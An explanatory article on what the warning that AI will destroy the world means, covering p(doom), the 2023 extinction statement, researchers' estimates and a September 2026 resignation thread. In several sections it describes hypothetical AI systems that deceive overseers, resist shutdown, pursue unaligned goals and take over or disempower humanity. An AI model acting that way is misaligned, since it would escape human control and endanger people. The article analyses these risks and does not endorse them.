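# What people mean when they say AI will destroy the world, and how the claim is understood

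## The different things "AI will destroy the world" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing programs, proving theorems or carrying out long office tasks. Some people who build it warn that it could kill everyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of three of the main AI companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed it, according to Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*.

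In ordinary talk, people shorten the warning to "AI will destroy the world", which leaves out a lot of detail. One speaker may mean that everyone will die, and another that people will survive but have no say in their future. A listener may think of mass unemployment or war, or take the phrase as just a figure of speech.

### What would be lost

Extinction is the death of every human being. The standard example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI tasked with making as many paper clips as possible goes to any length to find raw material. It eventually strips the planet of whatever people need to live, and everyone dies, even though harming them was never its goal.

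The claim that AI will cause human extinction is very demanding. The commentator Rob Archer (2026), in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, makes the point with an estimate that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That would still leave about three billion alive. People live scattered across the planet, and some depend very little on power grids or supply chains. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) put it in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an argument for extinction therefore needs a further mechanism that reaches the survivors.

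Archer's war is an example of collapse, in which civilization breaks down and many people die, but some survive and might recover. A recovery that takes centuries still counts. The EA Forum entry *Existential catastrophe* notes that people who speak loosely of "the end of the world" generally mean something of this kind.

Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future to AI systems. It could happen without any deaths, and people might be numerous and well off throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how it could happen gradually. Officials and companies hand one decision after another to systems that decide faster or better, and each handover is reasonable on its own. Meanwhile, the institutions through which people could object or take a decision back decay. Ordinary delegation doesn't count as disempowerment because whoever delegates can usually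 undo it.

Existential catastrophe is the umbrella term, and it causes the most confusion. It means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), whose definition covered both the annihilation of intelligent life originating on Earth and the permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sorts the possibilities by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form. A worldwide dictatorship that used advanced technology to hold power forever would fall in the last group, even though humanity and civilization would survive and the rulers could be human.

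Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe runs down, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. It also wouldn't be a disaster if our descendants evolved into a different species. And the definition would leave out a permanent dictatorship, which might be about as bad as extinction. However, Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for events that leave everyone in existence.

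A person can sincerely warn of existential catastrophe while describing a future in which the listener's grandchildren are rich and safe. *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a future in which AI systems take over the reachable galaxies and leave humanity the Solar System. The post says this clearly fits Bostrom's definition, but grants that many people wouldn't call it doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom* points out that many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would also count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare were rising rapidly.

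### One number, several predictions

AI researchers often give the danger a probability, which they call p(doom). The term began as an inside joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, an online community interested in careful reasoning, and became widely known in 2023, according to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. "Doom" is a vague word. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says it usually means extinction, permanent disempowerment or collapse, and also says there is no standard method for estimating p(doom).

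Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so the probability of existential catastrophe is at least as high as that of extinction, and it can be far higher. *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* gives the example of someone who keeps the word "doom" for the very worst outcomes, and who can therefore hold a p(doom) of 20% together with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe. A listener who hears "20%" may conclude that the speaker sees an 80% chance of things going well, when the speaker sees only a 2–10% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

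People also have different time periods in mind. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that some mean AI will kill us within five to ten years, and some mean within 80 to 200. Others mean that we will die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches human ability in all areas) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field). The last two are conditional probabilities, which leave open whether such AI will ever be built.

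A little arithmetic shows how much a condition can matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds the number, which there covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, from a chain of steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The other two terms are the chances that a takeover goes wrong because the AI's aims don't match ours (p₃), or because they do but it won't accept correction (p₄). Suppose Ana and Ben both think a takeover would have a 50% chance of going wrong. Ana is certain that transformative AI will arrive and thinks it would then have a 20% chance of taking over, so her p(doom) is 1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Ben thinks transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving but is certain that it would then take over, so his p(doom) is 0.2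 × 1 × 0.5, also 10%. If transformative AI does arrive, Ana's p(doom) stays at 10%, while Ben's rises to 50%.

Definitions also differ in whether they specify a cause. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that put the question to researchers in three wordings. The first was about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from "future AI advances", the second was about the same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a 100-year limit to the first. A researcher who mainly fears a terrorist with a capable AI assistant could give a high probability for the first and a low one for the second without contradiction.

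Estimates of the danger also depend on whether they account for what people do about it. A commenter under King's post objected that p(doom) isn't conditional on any response, so it sounds fixed when it should change with policy. *Taboo P(doom)* notes a related ambiguity: the term can mean the probability that a bad outcome happens or the probability that it is already inevitable. Someone who expects disaster unless governments act, and who also expects them to act, could honestly give a high number or a low one.

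### How listeners recognize exaggeration

All of this assumes that the listener thinks the speaker is making a prediction. Listeners often don't, and the philosophy of language offers a good explanation of why.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Paul Grice set out to explain how people mean something other than what their words state. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes following the maxim of Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for. A speaker who breaks the maxim secretly is lying, but a speaker can also break it so openly that the hearer is bound to notice, which Grice called flouting. The teaching page *Implicature* describes flouting as an obvious failure that signals the hearer to look for a further meaning.

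*Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* gives the example of someone complaining that it took "a million years" to get a table at a restaurant. The hearer knows this is false and knows that the speaker knows it too. The speaker can't be hoping to deceive anyone, so they must be expressing something else, in this case annoyance. The paper distinguishes this honest hyperbole from a dishonest kind, in which the speaker exaggerates to make something seem more than it is.

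It is doubtful that hearers work through the steps in that order. *Playing with Expectations*, a paper on how children come to understand humor, reports that later experiments made it psychologically implausible that people try the literal meaning first and turn to a figurative one only when that fails. It adds that current theories differ mainly in how they treat context. Two other studies show how context affects interpretation. *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022) modeled how a listener interprets phrases like "more than 100" and found that background knowledge about the likely quantity strongly affects what the phrase conveys. In the experiments of *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025), people read more into an ambiguous message when they believed an adult, rather than a four-year-old, had sent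 it. Neither study dealt with exaggeration, but listeners probably judge exaggerated remarks in the same way, by what they already think is likely and who they think is talking.

Most people have heard "the end of the world" used about exams, elections and football results, and every past prediction of the literal event has failed. The literal sense therefore looks obviously false, so listeners find another meaning, as competent listeners do with any obvious falsehood. In this rhetorical reading, the claim is exaggeration, metaphor, advertising or a show of feeling. In the literal reading, it is a sincere statement that the named outcome could happen.

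The inference can fail because flouting works only when both parties take the statement to be false. The listener has to guess what the speaker believes, and relies mostly on their own sense of what is absurd. If the speaker does believe that AI could kill everyone, the speaker hasn't flouted anything, and the listener has used good conversational skills but found a meaning that isn't there. The more absurd extinction seems to the listener, the surer they will be that the speaker is exaggerating.

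A modest number should make honest hyperbole less likely, because people exaggerate by going to extremes, as when they say they waited a million years for a table. "A one in ten chance that everyone dies" would be a strange thing to say just to let off steam. But a modest number doesn't rule out deliberate exaggeration, since anyone inflating a danger on purpose would want a figure that sounds considered.

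### Five questions to put to the sentence

Suppose an engineer at an AI company sincerely says, "There is a one in ten chance that AI systems acting on their own will kill every human being by 2050." The engineer has said what would act, what would be lost, how likely this is, and by when. A listener can misunderstand any one of these, or misjudge whether the engineer is sincere, and still understand the rest.

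One listener understands the deaths, the odds and the date but pictures a terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses "doom" for both dangers, people who use AI as a weapon and systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki add careless organizations and companies that cut corners to keep up with rivals. Confusing these dangers matters in practice because keeping criminals away from a system doesn't stop the system from acting by itself. Another listener understands that the AI itself is the danger but imagines that it hates people. That listener will object that software has no feelings, which doesn't answer the engineer, since the paper-clip machine had none either. Other listeners take "AI" to mean the industry, with its companies, data centers and job losses.

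The claim can also vary in what would be lost, even when the rest of it stays the same. The Scientific American essay argues that AI is an existential danger in the philosophical sense, because people lose the capacity to judge for themselves as algorithms take over decisions about hiring and loans. The species survives but is diminished. The essay deliberately contrasts this with the extinction claim, but a listener who knew only this sense of "existential" would think the engineer was worried about human character. A commenter on King's post thought the term had no clear meaning in plain English and preferred to name the outcome, whether extinction or AI takeover.

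People can misunderstand the likelihood in two ways. The cruder mistake is to turn "could" into "will", as the sentence "AI will destroy the world" does, even though the engineer gave nine chances in ten that it won't happen. The subtler mistake is to treat a speaker's confidence as if it were a figure calculated from records. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone could redo the sums. Cosmos Institute's essay contrasts that figure with p(doom), which always measures how confident the speaker is, although television audiences naturally hear it as something like Graunt's. Axios observes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane at those odds. Both can be true, because someone who guesses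 one in ten still thinks the thing might well happen.

Speakers constantly leave out the date by which they expect AI to destroy the world. If the engineer means "by 2050" but a listener assumes "next year", the engineer will look foolish when that year ends. If the listener assumes "some day", the claim becomes Greaves's truism that humanity must die out eventually, which worries nobody.

The last question is whether the speaker is sincere, which is separate from the content of the claim. Archer mentions a couple of theories about why AI companies might want to frighten people, dismisses them, and then asks how a machine could actually kill eight billion people. A listener can understand the engineer's sentence completely and still take it for a sales pitch, or be sure that the engineer means it and still think the engineer is wrong.

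The answers combine into a handful of readings.

| Reading | What acts | What is lost | How likely, by when | Is the speaker sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal: extinction | AI on its own, or people using it | Every human life | A real chance, often with no date | Yes |
| Literal: disempowerment | AI systems that hold the decisions | Human control, for good; people survive | A real chance, perhaps by slow steps | Yes |
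| Literal: collapse | AI on its own, or people using it | Civilization and many lives; survivors might recover | A real chance, often with no date | Yes |
| Social harm | The AI industry and its customers | Jobs, skills, judgment | Likely, or already under way | Yes, but "destroy" is loose |
| Rhetorical: feeling | Whatever upsets the speaker | Nothing on that scale | No forecast intended | About the feeling only |
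| Rhetorical: advertising | A company with something to sell | Nothing on that scale | A figure chosen for effect | No |

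## What the people who issue the warning say they mean

The obvious way to find out which of these meanings a speaker intends is to read what they said. Reporters shorten statements and headline writers shorten them again, so it helps to read the original and, for an interview, the question that prompted the answer.

### The sentence that hundreds of people signed

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers of the 22-word statement on extinction agreed that the world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Besides the company leaders, the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are the two most cited computer scientists; the two people who wrote the standard textbook on AI; and professors who study pandemics,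 climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign.

Anyone who signed the statement accepted that AI poses some risk of extinction, that people can reduce it, and that it deserves attention on the same scale as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, date, cause or remedy. A signer could put the risk at one in a thousand and still want it treated as a priority, because so much is at stake. But it's hard to read "extinction" as a figure of speech when the signers are asking governments to rank it with nuclear war.

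The statement doesn't name a cause, and this omission matters most for understanding what the signers meant. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described "numerous pathways" to disaster, among them people using AI to create bioweapons. In the press release, Hendrycks also spoke of future AIs that could themselves threaten human existence. A biologist worried about terrorists and a computer scientist worried about machines with their own aims could both sign without agreeing on how the disaster would happen.

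The organizers openly explained why they kept the statement short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble saying that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the sentence should "open up discussion". In their announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, the organizers say they hope to move "AI x-risk" further into the Overton window, the range of opinions a person can voice without seeming extreme. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which is broader than extinction, so even the organizers moved between the two terms within a few lines. They plainly wanted to influence people, which is compatible with meaning every word but helps explain why the statement commits its signers to so little.

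### The book that rules out exaggeration

The people who make the strongest form of the claim are also the most explicit that they mean it literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and both signed the 2023 statement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole. We are not exaggerating for effect." They expected readers to infer a milder meaning from a statement that seemed absurd, as Grice described, and tried to prevent it.

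Several steps in the rough outline of the argument below come from an encyclopedia article on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

1. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behavior line by line, and this kind of training doesn't let anyone specify the goals that a superintelligence would pursue.
2. The system will have goals all the same, and the authors think it "vanishingly unlikely" that these will match human values.
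3. Those goals will bring it into conflict with people, and it will win. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves, because that would take equal skill, but can predict who will lose.
4. A superintelligence wouldn't care about humans, but it would want the resources that humans need.
5. It therefore takes those resources, and humanity goes extinct.

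The third and fourth steps of the argument lead from harm to the death of everyone. A nuclear war might leave survivors, but the superintelligence in this argument could reach everyone and would have a use for whatever the last survivors live on. Like Bostrom's paper-clip machine, it could kill people without bearing them any malice.

The conclusion that everyone would die also depends on the AI being completely indifferent to people. If it cared about them even slightly, it might leave them a small share of the world's resources, and they would be disempowered but alive. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, but a reader can accept that humans would lose control and still reject the claim that they would all die.

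People often overlook the "if" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes the line about hyperbole correctly but then says Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines that will inevitably kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares call the situation "not hopeless", because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and people can still prevent it. They are nearly certain that everyone will die if someone builds it, and they wrote the book to make building it less likely. Someone who agreed with the whole book but expected governments to ban superintelligence could have quite a low p(doom).

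Yudkowsky accepted in an interview that the book might put some people off, but argued that someone eventually "has to say what's actually happening" (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Defense Department's AI center, endorsed the book on its website while remaining skeptical that AI is on course to cause extinction. He thought his skepticism might be a failure of imagination, and wanted precautions despite it.

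### What the best-known numbers cover

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI, gives the number people quote most often. NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton, godfather of AI, warns technology could wipe out humanity* reports on his BBC radio interview from December 2024. Asked whether his view of a possible AI apocalypse had changed, Hinton answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." He was estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next thirty years.

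Hinton means the warning literally. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes his explanation that, even without a human villain, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is an aim that a system adopts because it helps with the goal it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument, but Hinton puts the chance far lower and also worries about people using AI to attack others.

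Hinton puts much less weight on the exact figure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reports that a BBC television interviewer asked him that September about the warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it properly, though he thought 1% would be silly. He had once placed the danger 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now thought it might be ten years or less.

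That month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the number wasn't based on science or research. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) covers the reply Hinton gave to the Guardian. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton said he wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, not to predict anything. He compared it to a car that nobody would get into after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

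Hinton disclaims the precision of his number, but he still says he believes extinction is a real possibility. Exaggerating means claiming more than one believes, so the disclaimer is not an admission that he gave the number only for effect. Huang still has a point about how the figure affects an audience. Engineers can measure how often a car rolls over, so the comparison makes a guess sound more like a measurement.

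Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave another famous figure, 25%, at a conference in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the interviewer asked for his p(doom), which Axios explains as the probability that things go badly with AI and specifically that it destroys humanity. Amodei replied, "I really hate that term", and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He did not say whether going badly meant the destruction of humanity or something else.

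Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go very well, which leaves no room for a merely disappointing future. Either "really, really badly" covers everything short of a splendid future or, more likely, he was speaking loosely. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes the phrase to include threats to "societal systems", serious misuse and existential risks, but that is the magazine's interpretation. Amodei's January 2026 essay doesn't make the meaning much more precise. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarizes the essay as a warning of civilization-level damage, which could mean collapse, unless people intervene quickly and wisely.

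Amodei thinks extinction is possible, since he signed the 2023 statement, but his 25% figure doesn't show how much of that probability he assigns to extinction. Even so, Axios later listed the figure, alongside Hinton's, as an echo of an Anthropic colleague's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. Amodei has also objected to treating the warnings as rhetoric. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he complains that everyone assumes both optimists and doomers are exaggerating, and that nobody asks, "what if they're right?"

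Paul Christiano describes the softer outcome, disempowerment rather than extinction, most carefully. He once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it". He continues, "If that happens then most people could die." The main outcome he describes is therefore disempowerment, with mass death short of extinction as a possible consequence.

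Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In context, this is the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, not the risk that people will die. The two figures imply that the risk is growing, from 4% in the first year to about 6% in each of the following two if the first passes without such a loss. However, Christiano warns against relying on such calculations, because the numbers are subjective beliefs and don't come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates.

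Headlines have twice made Christiano's words starker. Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano on "irreversible loss of control", but the article is titled *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In an earlier podcast interview, Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead, and perhaps a 50% chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50% in its headline.

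Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, several of these speakers expect things to go well. Amodei gives that a 75% chance. Elon Musk, whose estimate of the risk has been as high as 20%, said in July 2025 that "most likely it'll be good". They are warning of a danger they consider unlikely but much too large to accept, so "AI will destroy the world" summarizes their warning poorly.

### What a survey of researchers found in 2023

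Famous speakers might have unusual views, so for a wider view people usually turn to the survey that Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, ran in October 2023. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, so it is now a historical record.

Each respondent saw one of three wordings of the main question, all of which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

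| Cause in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The second median is also twice the first, which is odd because losing control of an AI system is one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the 2022 survey produced the same gap. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a far larger effect from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates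 of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

The word "or" is a bigger problem for anyone trying to learn what AI researchers mean. A researcher who expected AI to take over and keep people comfortable could give the same answer as one who expected everybody to die. The survey therefore has no figure for extinction alone, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

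The same article includes researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought they came from a "doomer" perspective, and complained that for some of them respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. A separate question about the long-run effects of such machines does include that assumption, but the three questions in the table don't state it. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist organizations, which often treat AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

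Critics also doubted that the respondents were typical. Only 15% of the people with working email addresses replied, and Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to do so. She also pointed out that the venues didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics.

Grace and colleagues answered that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and that invitations to more than 20,000 people typically bring in about 10%. They had kept the invitation vague so that worried researchers wouldn't be especially drawn to it, offered everyone $50, and checked for bias and found none that would change the results much. Grace also argued that AI researchers should be asked in at least one survey whether they consider extinction a real concern.

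The reply doesn't rule out a skewed sample, but a rough calculation limits how much that could matter. In the question about long-run effects, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, with human extinction as the example. Even if everyone who didn't respond would have put the chance below 5%, about one in twelve of the researchers invited would still have put it at 5% or more. The worry therefore extended well beyond a few famous names, though we can't infer much from this about the typical researcher.

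When the survey asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A respondent could give either answer and still think the danger is real, because the public may be afraid of the wrong things.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put the first question to people attending a talk on Soares's book at Harvard. The median answer before the talk was around 50%. But the attendees had chosen to come, few called themselves experts, and they were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

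### Where the speakers agree and part

The claims differ in which futures would make them true. Suppose that by 2045 AI systems run the world, nobody can take back control, and eight billion people live in comfort. The loss of control Christiano describes would have happened, but not the extinction to which Hinton gave a 10–20% chance. Yudkowsky and Soares would have been wrong, because someone built superintelligence and everyone is still alive. The survey respondents' probabilities covered both this future and one with no people in it. It is unclear from Amodei's remark whether this future would count as going "really, really badly".

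If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus that killed everyone, that would be extinction from AI in the sense of the 2023 statement. Hinton mentions lethal AI-made viruses among the dangers. But it would not involve the loss of control that Christiano describes. It would also neither confirm nor refute the book's argument, because nobody would have built a superintelligence.

The people who issue the warning all think AI could bring disaster to humanity as a whole. They present this as a real possibility, not as an exaggerated way of describing unemployment. They disagree, more than their critics and admirers often suppose, about whether people would die or lose control, whether the AI or its users would be responsible, how likely the disaster is, and how soon it could come.

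None of this proves that they believe it. An insincere author could write "We are not exaggerating" as easily as a sincere one. Authors want to sell books and executives want to impress investors, which gives them reason to overstate their fear, but there is also pressure to sound calm. Coxon alleged that senior people at AI companies choose calm words for the press but admit in private that they are frightened. Commenters on Christiano's post discussed how far he had softened his tone because he was now a director, though one still found it stark by his earlier standards. Public statements can therefore overstate or understate a speaker's private fear, and readers can't tell which from the words alone.

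## How the September 2026 warnings spread and were answered

In September 2026, one such warning drew far more attention than earlier ones. The people who issued it insisted that they meant it literally, and most of them worked for the companies they were warning about. Their posts were public and time-stamped, so readers can compare what they wrote with how others interpreted it.

### Seven posts on a Tuesday evening

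On the evening of September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, wrote on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from a huge body of text. In the first of his seven posts, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". "Self-improving" means that AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable, so progress could become too fast for the people in charge to control.

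Coxon stated the claim plainly in the third post, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes at length. "Gambling with our lives" is a stock phrase that people also use about hospital budgets, but here he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He continued, "This is not a marketing stunt." If anything, he thought, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting their fear in private.

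Coxon was telling readers that people at AI companies understated their worries in public, though most readers probably assumed these people were exaggerating. If he was right, the companies' calm statements were poor evidence of what the speakers thought. But he was describing private conversations, which readers could not check. His post was also mainly about what insiders believe and offered little argument that they are right.

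According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon wrote in the later posts that the remedy might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but felt it had to get there first because it believed nobody else would act responsibly.

In interviews over the next two days he was equally literal, and in one respect milder. He told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly" and pointed instead to industry leaders who have said on record that human extinction is possible. He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. That fits the thread only if he considers racing itself irresponsible, which he does seem to. According to the same interview, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months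 before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

Coxon also told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), that the development of AI didn't look so different from "Terminator" or other science fiction films. The comparison drew on films viewers already knew, but it was risky for someone who wanted them to take the danger as real, because those films are fiction.

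### Colleagues who agreed, though not on the same thing

Less than 90 minutes after the third post, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and works on the problem Coxon was describing. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

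Others followed, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by nine researchers and executives, including Coxon. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that it had been "literally my day job" to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival. He said that he and his colleagues were simply scared and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing", meaning marketing too clever for its own good. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

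News reports generally treated these posts as one warning. Set side by side, they differ a good deal.

| Speaker | Outcome named | Probability given | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic | AI kills everyone | None | The end of the decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None | Possibly the next few years |
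| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | AI kills everyone on the planet | None | No date |
| Anna Wang, Anthropic | Unspecified risks from self-improving AI | None | No date |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Many ways for AI to go badly | Unsure about "literal extinction" | No date |

Hubinger is the only person in the table who gave a number, 10%. He switched from "we" to "I personally" when he gave it, so he was presenting it as his own estimate rather than Anthropic's.

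The dates don't match either. "By the end of the decade" meant within about four years, while "within the next decade" meant by 2036. Readers can easily merge the two into a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which nobody in the table claimed. The summary at the top of paddo's post does this when it reports that Hubinger put extinction at over 10% "this decade", although the post itself quotes him correctly. The difference matters because a 10% risk over ten years is much lower per year than the same risk over four.

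Marks leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, responded dryly to his phrase "(or similarly bad outcomes)" by asking what could be similarly bad. Marks presumably meant other existential catastrophes, such as permanent disempowerment, but he was writing for millions of people who had never heard of the idea.

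Benthall also complained that the warnings didn't specify the danger. He treats risk as a product, R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable the exposed thing is. The warnings set E at its maximum, every human life from some early date onward. But they identified the hazard only as "AI", which covers too many things to have a probability.

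Wolfe wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction," but he saw a number of ways for AI to go poorly. He found the current pace terrifying and thought that, at that pace, humanity would be "quite lucky" to find the narrow path between them and stay on it. He was therefore less definite than Hubinger about extinction, but perhaps gloomier overall, since Hubinger's figure allows for a good outcome being the most likely. Zeteo counted Wolfe among nine experts "warning it could kill us all very soon", though his post doesn't give that warning.

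It's hard to tell how common such views are inside the companies. Zeteo sought out people who agreed with Coxon, and an employee who thought he was exaggerating had little to gain by saying so to an angry crowd. An employee who agreed also had reasons to keep quiet, including the risk to their job. Wang called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers", and Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Both were well placed to know, but these were impressions rather than counts.

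### What 169 million views amount to

Coxon's first post had 86 million views by the morning of September 9, Harding reported in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. Later that day, Axios reported more than 115 million. By September 10 the post had passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). On September 13, paddo recorded 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts.

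About half of those views had therefore accumulated by the first morning, before Coxon appeared on CNN that Wednesday night, so television didn't start the surge. Coxon did have help from The Wall Street Journal, which published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread went up, and from three AI policy accounts that shared the thread within 15 minutes. As paddo says, people who leave a company with a message to deliver often arrange this kind of support in advance.

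Several journalists treated views as a count of people or accounts. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) says that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg writes of over 100 million accounts. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen. Someone who scrolls past it on a phone and later on a laptop can add two views without reading it. The number of people who read the post must be smaller than 169 million, but nobody outside X can say by how much.

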